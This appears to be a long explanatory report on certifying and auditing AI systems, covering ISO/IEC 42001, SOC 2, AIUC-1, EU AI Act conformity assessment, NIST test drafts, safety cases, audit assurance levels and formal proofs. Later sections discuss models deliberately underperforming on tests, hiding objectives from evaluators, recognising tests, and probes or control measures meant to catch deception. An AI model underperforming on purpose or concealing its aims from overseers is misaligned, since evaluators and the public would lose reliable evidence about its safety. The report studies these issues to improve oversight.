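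To make the requirement about weapons certifiable, somebody would have to narrow it. It might read: "In a trial following a set protocol, version 4.1 of this model, with its safeguards on, raises novices' success rate on a stand-in task by no more than five percentage points compared with internet search." The narrowed requirement meets all four conditions. But the certificate would cover only novices, one task and one version, so it would not establish that the model cannot help build a weapon.

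Laws often fall between these cases. A European ban in force since 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The object and the criterion are fairly clear, but the text gives no number for "sufficiently". A court can decide what is sufficient in each case after hearing both sides, but a certifier would need the threshold before starting work.

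### What the main documents cover

| Document | What somebody examines | Who examines it | When they look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management system for AI | A certification body | At least once a year, with a full reassessment every three years |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over an information system | An accounting firm | Usually every year, in a new report |
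| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | The standard's owner and an auditor it has accredited | Every quarter, for the technical tests |
| EU declaration of conformity | A high-risk AI system | The provider, in some cases with an outside body | After any substantial modification |

#### ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants this certificate must adopt an AI policy, set criteria for acceptable risk, and assess both the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It then chooses controls and uses internal audits and management reviews to check that the arrangements work. An annex lists 38 controls. The company explains in a statement of applicability which controls it has adopted and why it has left out the others.

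The company has considerable freedom in setting its risk criteria. Suppose the bank's vendor decides that one disclosure per 100 attacks is acceptable. The laboratory measured a rate of 0.3%, so the vendor records the risk as acceptable. If the auditor finds that staff measured, recorded and reviewed the figure as their procedure requires, the auditor has little reason to object. A competitor that accepts only one disclosure per million attacks can hold the same certificate. The bank would therefore learn more from the vendor's risk criteria and statement of applicability than from the certificate.

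ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, with requirements including what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Certifiers were issuing certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the bank should check whether its vendor's certifier has since adopted it.

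Under the general rules, the certifier first reviews the company's documents and readiness, then examines how the company works in practice. The certifier may not consult on a management system that it certifies, or let a client use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms. If the vendor puts its ISO/IEC 42001 badge on the agent's login screen, the bank can complain to the certifier.

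#### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, although vendors often call it a certificate. Licensed accountants assess controls over an organisation's information systems against criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The auditor's opinion in the bank's file, which covers controls over payments and customer data, resembles a SOC 2 report.

The SOC 2 criteria come in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides which of the others to include. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes information completely and accurately, is the most relevant to whether an AI agent does its job properly. A vendor can leave it out and still truthfully tell customers that it has a SOC 2 report.

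In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any exceptions. The bank might read that the accountant sampled 25 former employees and found that two had kept their passwords for a month after leaving. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not list tests or exceptions.

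The report also includes the vendor's description of its system, which shows the limits of what the accountant examined. Many vendors build agents on a model that another company hosts, and SOC 2 lets them exclude that company's controls from the examination. The bank could then hold a clean opinion that doesn't cover the company whose servers process its customers' conversations.

The AICPA is revising both parts of the SOC 2 framework. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that comments on the draft trust services criteria close on 15 January 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026), also from CPA Practice Advisor, covers a separate draft on how companies should describe their systems.

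#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 applies to AI agents, so it fits what the bank is buying more closely than the other two standards do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private firm with an interest in insuring agents, developed it. An assessment begins with deciding which agents to cover, and a company with several usually starts with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. AIUC's team then gathers policies, technical documents and evidence of safeguards, identifies gaps, and works with the company to close them. Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks.

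The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor can partly decide what counts as part of the agent. The bank should check that the certified agent has the same tools and data access as the one it is being offered. If the certified version could only answer questions and the bank's version can move money, the certificate covers a less dangerous product than the one the bank would use.

KPMG became the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain the certificate. CFO Dive reports that the certificate covers an agent that interviews the firm's own staff by voice to collect their expertise. A KPMG representative called the certification "evidence of rigor" but said it did not eliminate risks.

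Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering in October 2026, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes quarterly retesting of the agent. The pairing makes sense because accountants know how to examine a company's controls and technical testers know how to attack an agent. The buyer still gets separate conclusions about the vendor's controls and the agent, and a clean opinion on the vendor's password controls doesn't make up for a weak result in the agent's tests.

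Quarterly retesting limits how long a certificate can be out of date, but if the vendor replaces the agent's model the day after a test, customers may still use an untested version for almost three months. The bank could require in its contract that the vendor retest whenever it changes the model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering promising. Her company sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the market's growth. She also warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. That warning applies to AIUC, which helps companies close the gaps it finds and then tests their agents. The general rules for management-system certifiers are stricter on this point.

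### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people's credit. The bank's customer-service agent probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk, but a tool from the same vendor for deciding who gets a loan probably would.

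For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses the system itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the system's design process and post-sale monitoring are consistent with that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Under ISO/IEC 17000, this is first-party assessment, so the CE mark on a credit-scoring tool gives a bank the vendor's legally binding declaration but no independent evidence of compliance.

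Outside assessment comes from notified bodies, organisations that a member state has designated for the task and notified to the Commission. They mainly assess certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, and AI inside products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. For biometric systems, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can run its own tests. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

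#### The presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not give a figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The Commission asks one of the recognised European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, manufacturers who rely on the standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

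This presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. A provider may show compliance in some other way, but then it has to persuade the authorities that its way is good enough. Lawyers will usually advise providers to follow the standard.

For biometric systems, whether a provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards also affects who can assess compliance. A provider that has applied them in full may choose to assess its own system. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must do the assessment unless the Commission has issued its own specifications. Late standards could therefore create more work for notified bodies just as member states are setting up the system for appointing them.

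The standards are very late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that in May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was ready, and the others were still in development.

That standard is EN 18286, which specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published the reference, according to Digital Policy Alert. It mainly gives providers a clearer way to comply with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything." The maker of a credit-scoring tool now has a harmonised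 standard for organising its work, but none for showing that the tool is accurate enough. ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet that need, because it is not harmonised and gives no presumption of conformity under the Act.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, had experts working on EN 18286 from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". This description is fair and precise, since only the processes can be verified.

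Legislators responded to the delays by moving the deadlines:

| Rules for | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models, including frontier models, have separate rules and do not go through this conformity assessment. The Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. It points providers to the code of practice, which it presents as a comparable compliance tool, but following the code does not earn a developer a certificate. European Parliament Research also notes that only harmonised standards can give the presumption of conformity.

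### NIST's drafts on how to test

American work has concentrated on test methods. NIST's documents are voluntary and most are still drafts, so a laboratory could use parts of them, but a certifier could not yet treat them as settled requirements.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them so that later standards can use the same terms. NIST is also preparing a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, which formal standards bodies can use as a starting point. It took comments on the outline until September 2025 and wants the finished document to fit with ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. In May 2026, one of the six task groups in NIST's AI consortium was still devoted to the zero draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

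NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft AI 800-2 and acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". According to ExecutiveGov, a companion publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, which are often confused in test reports. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

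Whether a standard specifies benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger population, the standard error of its generalised accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With a pass mark of 75%, the model passes on benchmark accuracy, but the laboratory cannot be 95% confident that its generalised accuracy is high enough. If a standard required "75% accuracy" without saying which kind, two honest laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same data.

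The newest draft, NIST's SP 2400-801, is relevant to the weapons requirement. It covers measuring the uplift that people get from AI (which the government now calls "SI", for super intelligence). In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST requests comments on the draft by 22 February 2027.

The narrowed requirement above allowed an uplift of at most five percentage points. Suppose a laboratory puts n volunteers in each of two groups, one with the model and one with internet search, and 20% of each group succeed. The observed uplift is zero, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true uplift is

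1.645 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n)

With 40 people in each group, the bound is about 15 points, so the model fails despite showing no uplift. The bound falls to five points when each group has about 350 people. Even then, a model with no true uplift would fail about half the time, because chance will often put its group slightly ahead. The laboratory would need about 1,100 people in each group for such a model to pass nine times out of ten.

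Few laboratories could afford that for every new version of a model. A cheaper trial would need a looser limit or a lower confidence level. Agreed methods can make these trade-offs visible and the results comparable, but somebody with political responsibility would still have to decide how much uplift is tolerable.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants around the world. European law required a notified body to assess its quality system, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland did so from the late 1990s. PIP had approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but in 2010 French inspectors found that it had been filling many implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

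TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for damages. She argued that if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that the company was not using the approved silicone.

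In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body certifying devices had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court added that the system existed to protect patients as well as to regulate manufacturers, but that national law governed when a negligent certifier must compensate patients.

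National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it saw no sign that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held the firm negligent in a case other women had brought. A certifier's legal duty thus depended partly on which warning signs a judge thought it should have noticed.

The certificate covered a system of design and manufacture, and an auditor can examine such a system honestly and still miss a deliberate switch of ingredients. Patients could reasonably have expected more from a CE mark on an object inside their bodies. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 comes closer to meeting that expectation by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices.

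An AI vendor could deceive a certifier in a similar way with less effort. It could show auditors a carefully tested model and serve customers a cheaper one, without changing any documents. Invoices from its cloud supplier and logs of which model answered each request would correspond to PIP's delivery notes. Where the AI Act requires a notified body for a biometric system, that body must audit the provider periodically and *may* run further tests on the system during those audits. The medical rules oblige notified bodies to test samples, which gives an AI certifier worried about another PIP a reason to use its power to test even when nothing looks wrong.

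### When to standardise

An early standard can lock in a poor method. With a simple set-up, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, against 71% with better tools. If a committee had made the simple set-up the official method, every accredited laboratory could have reproduced the 5% and badly underestimated the model. ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years. The damage would be worse under a rule like Europe's, because a developer that followed the official method would also be legally presumed to have complied.

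Standards may also go unused. Lane, whose report for NIST sketches how to judge whether AI standards achieve their goals, told GovCIO Media & Research that people who simply ask for standards will get plenty, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted" (*NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*).

In the 2026 regulation, European legislators blamed late standards and late national arrangements for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". People who apply for jobs or loans will also wait an extra 16 months for the Act's protections. In the United States, a White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In the meantime, private schemes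 such as AIUC-1 fill the gap with requirements that their owners choose.

Writing standards quickly can also reduce scrutiny of them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced a request for more openness about how the organisations concerned write these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A committee that decides how accurate a credit-scoring tool must be is also deciding how many people a bank may wrongly refuse, so the decision should not be left to engineers alone.

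The arguments for setting standards now and for waiting apply to different kinds of standard. Definitions and record-keeping rules go out of date slowly, so there is little reason to delay them. A prescribed way of attacking a model may be obsolete within a year, and a performance limit is only as good as the method used to measure it. AIUC tries to address this by revising its standard much more often than ISO would. As a result, a certificate may not mean the same thing from one year to the next, so a buyer has to check the version.

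A standard can also require laboratories to disclose their test set-up when the best method is still unsettled. If a standard had required this in 2024, readers of the 5% result would have seen how little the testers had tried.

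## Safety cases, assurance levels and mathematical proof

When a laboratory discloses its test set-up, readers can judge how much weight to give a test score, but they still need an explanation of why the score shows that the system is safe enough to use. A safety case provides that explanation in writing. Its writers start with a top claim, such as "this pump is safe for routine use", and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. At each step, they have to argue why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

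Engineers developed the idea of a safety case after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). The arguments in a safety case are mostly inductive, so even a good one makes its conclusion probable rather than certain.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a developer can argue that a model is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a given harm even without safeguards. In a control argument, the claim is that the model could not cause the harm with its safeguards on. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that the model could cause the harm but reliably would not. Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at AISI, wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks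 because inability arguments are the simplest kind.

### A safety case for a small model

Suppose a developer wants to release a small, cheap language model, M, and claims that M cannot give a novice serious help with a cyberattack. In the template, serious help means raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure.

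The developer cannot let volunteers attack a real power station, so it uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The case below is a simplified version of the template, and its numbers are invented.

| Claim | Support | Where tests enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has identified the easiest attacks that would do serious harm | Expert analysis of attackers, methods and targets, with outside review | Nowhere |
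| 2. If people use M for a new kind of attack, the developer will notice and respond in time | Plans for monitoring and for emergencies | Nowhere before release |
| 3. Anyone who does badly on the puzzles would also fail at the real attacks | Expert opinion, and trials with people of known skill | In part |
| 4. A pass mark of 10 puzzles out of 40 separates apprentices from novices | With only internet search, apprentices solve 12 on average and novices 4 | A trial with people |
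| 5. M stays below the pass mark | M alone solves 3, and novices using M solve 4 on average | Automated runs and a trial with people |
| 6. The testers drew out everything M can do | Extra tools, further training on similar puzzles, and outside review of the transcripts | In part |
| 7. Nothing else could make the scores misleading | None | Nowhere |

The tests support claims 4 and 5 well. M solved 3 of the 40 puzzles (7.5%) by itself. If those puzzles are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 18%, which is below the 25% pass mark.

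Claim 7 asserts that a list is complete, and no test supports it. Goemans and colleagues include several claims of this kind and leave some of them "as an assumption unsupported by evidence". For example, they list two reasons why a model might score below its real ability, poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance, and assume there are no others.

Claim 1 is that the developer's threat model includes the attacks that matter, which no test can show. The developer may need a government's help with this claim because some attack methods are secret. The template covers only the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that fails at them will also fail at harder ones. This inference is more reliable for people than for language models, which sometimes fail an easy task but succeed at one that most people find harder.

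Claim 2 is weaker than its equivalent in the template, which states that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues support the stronger claim with evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to it. That argument would be hard to write, because a plan for reacting to an attack has no bearing on whether one will happen. Goemans and colleagues themselves point out that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They call such objections defeaters and want developers to include them in the safety case.

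Small doubts also add up. A reader who is 95% sure of each of the seven claims, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only about 70% sure of the top claim, because 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false and leave probabilities to later research. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. The 70% is therefore better read as a warning about relying on many plausible claims at once than as a precise estimate.

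The developers of the strongest models can no longer use this argument. Computer Weekly reported AISI's finding that models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. OpenAI would have to rely on a control argument, which depends on safeguards that AISI switched off for that test. A developer that publishes its model's weights can hardly use a control argument either, since users can remove the safeguards.

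Developers have not settled on a standard form for safety cases either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sketch built around "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, but does not claim that it would be sound even for near-term systems. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) still found no coherent structure that developers could reuse across different models and regulations.

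### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. A safety case finished the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which reported in 2009. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in *Normalisation of Deviance*, published in the London Review of Books. The people who worked on it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

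According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the base that flew and maintained the Nimrods took part, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that later destroyed a Nimrod. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", and found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and ignore the substance.

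M's developer could easily repeat this. If the company has already announced a release date, the engineers who write the safety case know what it must conclude. They could choose puzzles that M does badly on without writing anything false. Goemans and colleagues list this problem among their defeaters and suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

Hawkins thinks the remedy is to change how people write safety cases, which requires no new notation or software. In his method, writers look for challenges to each layer of claims before starting the next. One kind of challenge, a rebuttal, is evidence that a claim is false. A report that a teenager had used M to break into a water company would rebut the top claim. An undercutting challenge shows that the support for a claim is weak but leaves open whether the claim is true. If M turned out to have failed 20 puzzles because the testers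 forgot to install a program it needed, that would undercut claim 5.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still calls "invaluable". He recommended making them short, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

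If developers write the safety case for M in-house, as he advises, third parties could look for flaws in it. An outside firm will know less about M than its developers do, but it may be better than they are at finding flaws in the case. AISI has suggested that developers send safety cases to third parties for this kind of review.

Even supporters of safety cases have little evidence that they work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call this evidence poor because it consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They say the same of most safety activities, because nobody can afford to build the same power station twice to compare methods. Complaints about paperwork have also continued since Nimrod. In November 2025, the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that safety cases return to their original purpose as documents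 for the operators' own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are particularly exposed to this danger because they write their safety cases so late. A typical AI safety case covers a finished model and argues that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because its designers reduced the risks at every stage, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes another departure from normal practice. Engineers usually list the hazards first and then argue that they have controlled each one, but an argument that a model is unable to scheme against its developers did not follow this approach.

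Feakins and colleagues want developers to record safety decisions from the first choice of training data until the model is retired. These records would help most where a developer can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, before training. They would help less with M, because a model that can write ordinary software has already learned much of what an attacker needs. AI developers are also much less able than aircraft engineers to predict how a design decision will change the finished product. Evidence about those decisions is therefore weaker, and the safety argument has to rely more on the final tests.

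### What an auditor can check at each assurance level

M's developer produced its safety case, and how far an outsider can confirm it depends mainly on access. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on this basis, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

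| Level | Time | Access | Scope | Resistance to deception | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test access to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | One system | Almost none, because the auditor takes most company statements on trust | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence of a particular danger |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the models' internals, test logs and staff | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Exposes carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not planned fraud | The auditor reproduced the company's results, and the company followed its own release rules |
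| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, records and relevant staff | The whole company | Exposes most concealment, unless somebody has tampered with the monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The whole company, including its hardware | Withstands a rich company that is determined to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

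At AAL-1, an auditor could check claim 5 by giving M a fresh set of puzzles with its filters off. At AAL-2, the auditor would verify most or all of the safety case. That includes repeating some of the developer's own tests and using access to M's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. The auditor would also compare the statistical patterns in M's output with those of the product on sale, which could reveal that the developer had switched models, as PIP switched silicone.

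The scope widens at higher levels because an auditor can be right about one product and still mislead people about the company. M may have excellent safeguards while a version for a large customer has none. The developer may also protect M's public service well but store the weights carelessly, and a thief who copied them could run M without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. Auditors at AAL-3 are far less likely to make them because they can examine anything in the company.

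Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it gives better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. They estimate it costs about $300,000 to $600,000. They want the leading developers, where a missed danger would matter more, to move up to AAL-2 soon, at a cost of around $1 million or more. They stress that these prices are loose guesses. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, provided companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

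If the minimum were AAL-1, a company could advertise that it had passed an audit even though auditors at that level cannot detect differences between what the company has written down and what its staff do. Buyers who did not know the level might give the claim too much credit.

The upper levels need tools and institutions that do not yet exist in usable form. An AAL-3 auditor has to account for all the computing power a company uses, because unexplained use could mean a hidden training run. This accounting is technically difficult. Someone other than the company must also pay the auditor. Companies will not give outsiders their model weights without a secure place to examine them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested one with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

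AAL-4 is harder still. Auditors would need chips that can prove what they have run, and would destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Several independent teams would repeat the checks. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for agreements between states such as the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

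All these precautions guard against a company deceiving its auditors. Even an honest company that opened every record might not know that its model was hiding something.

### Can behaviour reveal a hidden objective?

A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues without revealing it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

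Seth and Sankarapu begin with a survey of 21 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, from which they conclude that governments increasingly require evidence that models have no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and cannot cause a catastrophe. They read a good deal into the documents. By their own account, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, explicitly requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. They only infer that a meaningful report would have to establish the absence of hidden objectives. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text, and accept that many regulators may have chosen to require good procedures instead of proven results. Their concern applies better to the public, who may assume that a developer's report establishes more than the law required.

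Their central premise is that a model which hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This is true of a model that hides perfectly. If it sometimes slips, a clean record is worth something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the model has a hidden objective, and d the chance that the tests would expose it. After a clean result, the chance that the model has one is

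p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The value of behavioural evidence depends on how likely the tests are to expose a hidden objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has one. If the tests would expose it 60% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If they would never expose it, the chance stays at 10%.

Researchers can estimate d by training hidden objectives into models and asking other teams to find them. Seth and Sankarapu describe one such blind exercise, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals clearly outperformed a team without access to the data. But planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and d is lower by an unknown amount when models recognise tests. Behavioural tests can therefore reduce suspicion of a hidden objective, but nobody can yet say by how much.

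Seth and Sankarapu's next premise concerns an "audit gap", which they define as the difference between the access that a law's accepted evidence requires and the access that outside testers can get. They do not apply the definition consistently. They say that the evidence accepted under SB 53 requires only behavioural tests and documents, which some outside testers already get, yet they give the law their worst rating. In this case they are rating how far the evidence falls short of the claim it is meant to support, which more access might not fix.

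They also expect the gap to persist, because companies want to release products quickly, governments want to keep up with rivals, and behavioural tests are easier than the alternatives. This explanation is plausible, though they don't claim to have proved it. These pressures might lead people to rely on weak evidence, but they don't affect how weak the evidence is.

Finally, they propose to supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model, gathered by three methods. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether, say, an answer is deceptive. They can also use activation patching, replacing part of that activity to see how the behaviour changes. Third, they can compare the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would reproduce all three analyses in a secure environment, judge the results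 against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if it was a failure.

A probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a model gave a million answers and 100 of them were deceptive, the probe would, at those rates, catch at least 95 of the deceptive answers and also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real. A probe like this could help investigators decide where to look, but a few alarms would prove little about the model.

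The proposed pilot would also miss its main target, hidden objectives. To take part, a developer must make a claim that the verifier can test, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with bioweapons. A model could pass on that claim and still have a hidden objective about something else. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a probe may work without identifying the mechanism that matters, that developers could train models to do well on it, and that secure environments cannot yet handle the full procedure for the largest models. They say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

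A control argument of the kind Korbak and colleagues sketched in 2025 concerns whether the restrictions around a model would limit the harm even if the model had bad aims. Seth and Sankarapu correctly reply that this is a different question from the one about the model's nature, but it is often the one a buyer needs answered. A bank, for example, wants to know whether its agent can disclose account details to a stranger, whatever the agent's aims are, and engineers can sometimes prove part of the answer.

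### Proving a property for every input

Suppose the bank's agent can read an account only by sending a request to a small program, the gateway. Engineers could write this specification:

*For every request, if the gateway returns the record of customer c, the caller has passed the identity check for c.*

They would then prove that every path through the gateway's code satisfies it. The proof would hold however the language model behaved, even if it were confused, manipulated or hostile. It would also cover every possible request, whereas the bank's laboratory tested 2,000 conversations.

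The agent could still leak customer data. An impostor who has bought a customer's security answers will pass the identity check, and the gateway will return the record as specified. The agent might also remember one caller's balance and mention it to the next, because the specification covers the gateway but not the agent's memory. The proof would be valid in both cases. A proof checker confirms that the code meets the specification but cannot detect that the bank needed a different specification.

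Proving something about the neural network itself is much harder. Networks consist of simple units, and one of them might compute

h = max(0, 2x − y + 1)

If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y + 1 lies between 0 and 3, and so does h. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. But a method that tracks only ranges can overestimate them. If two units both output x and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, yet the method can only place it between −1 and 1. Over dozens of layers, the overestimate can grow until the bound is useless.

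Exact methods avoid the slack by considering which units are active (above zero). A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of activity. Large language models have far more units than that. Some exact methods can rule out many patterns at once, but Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, because engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software.

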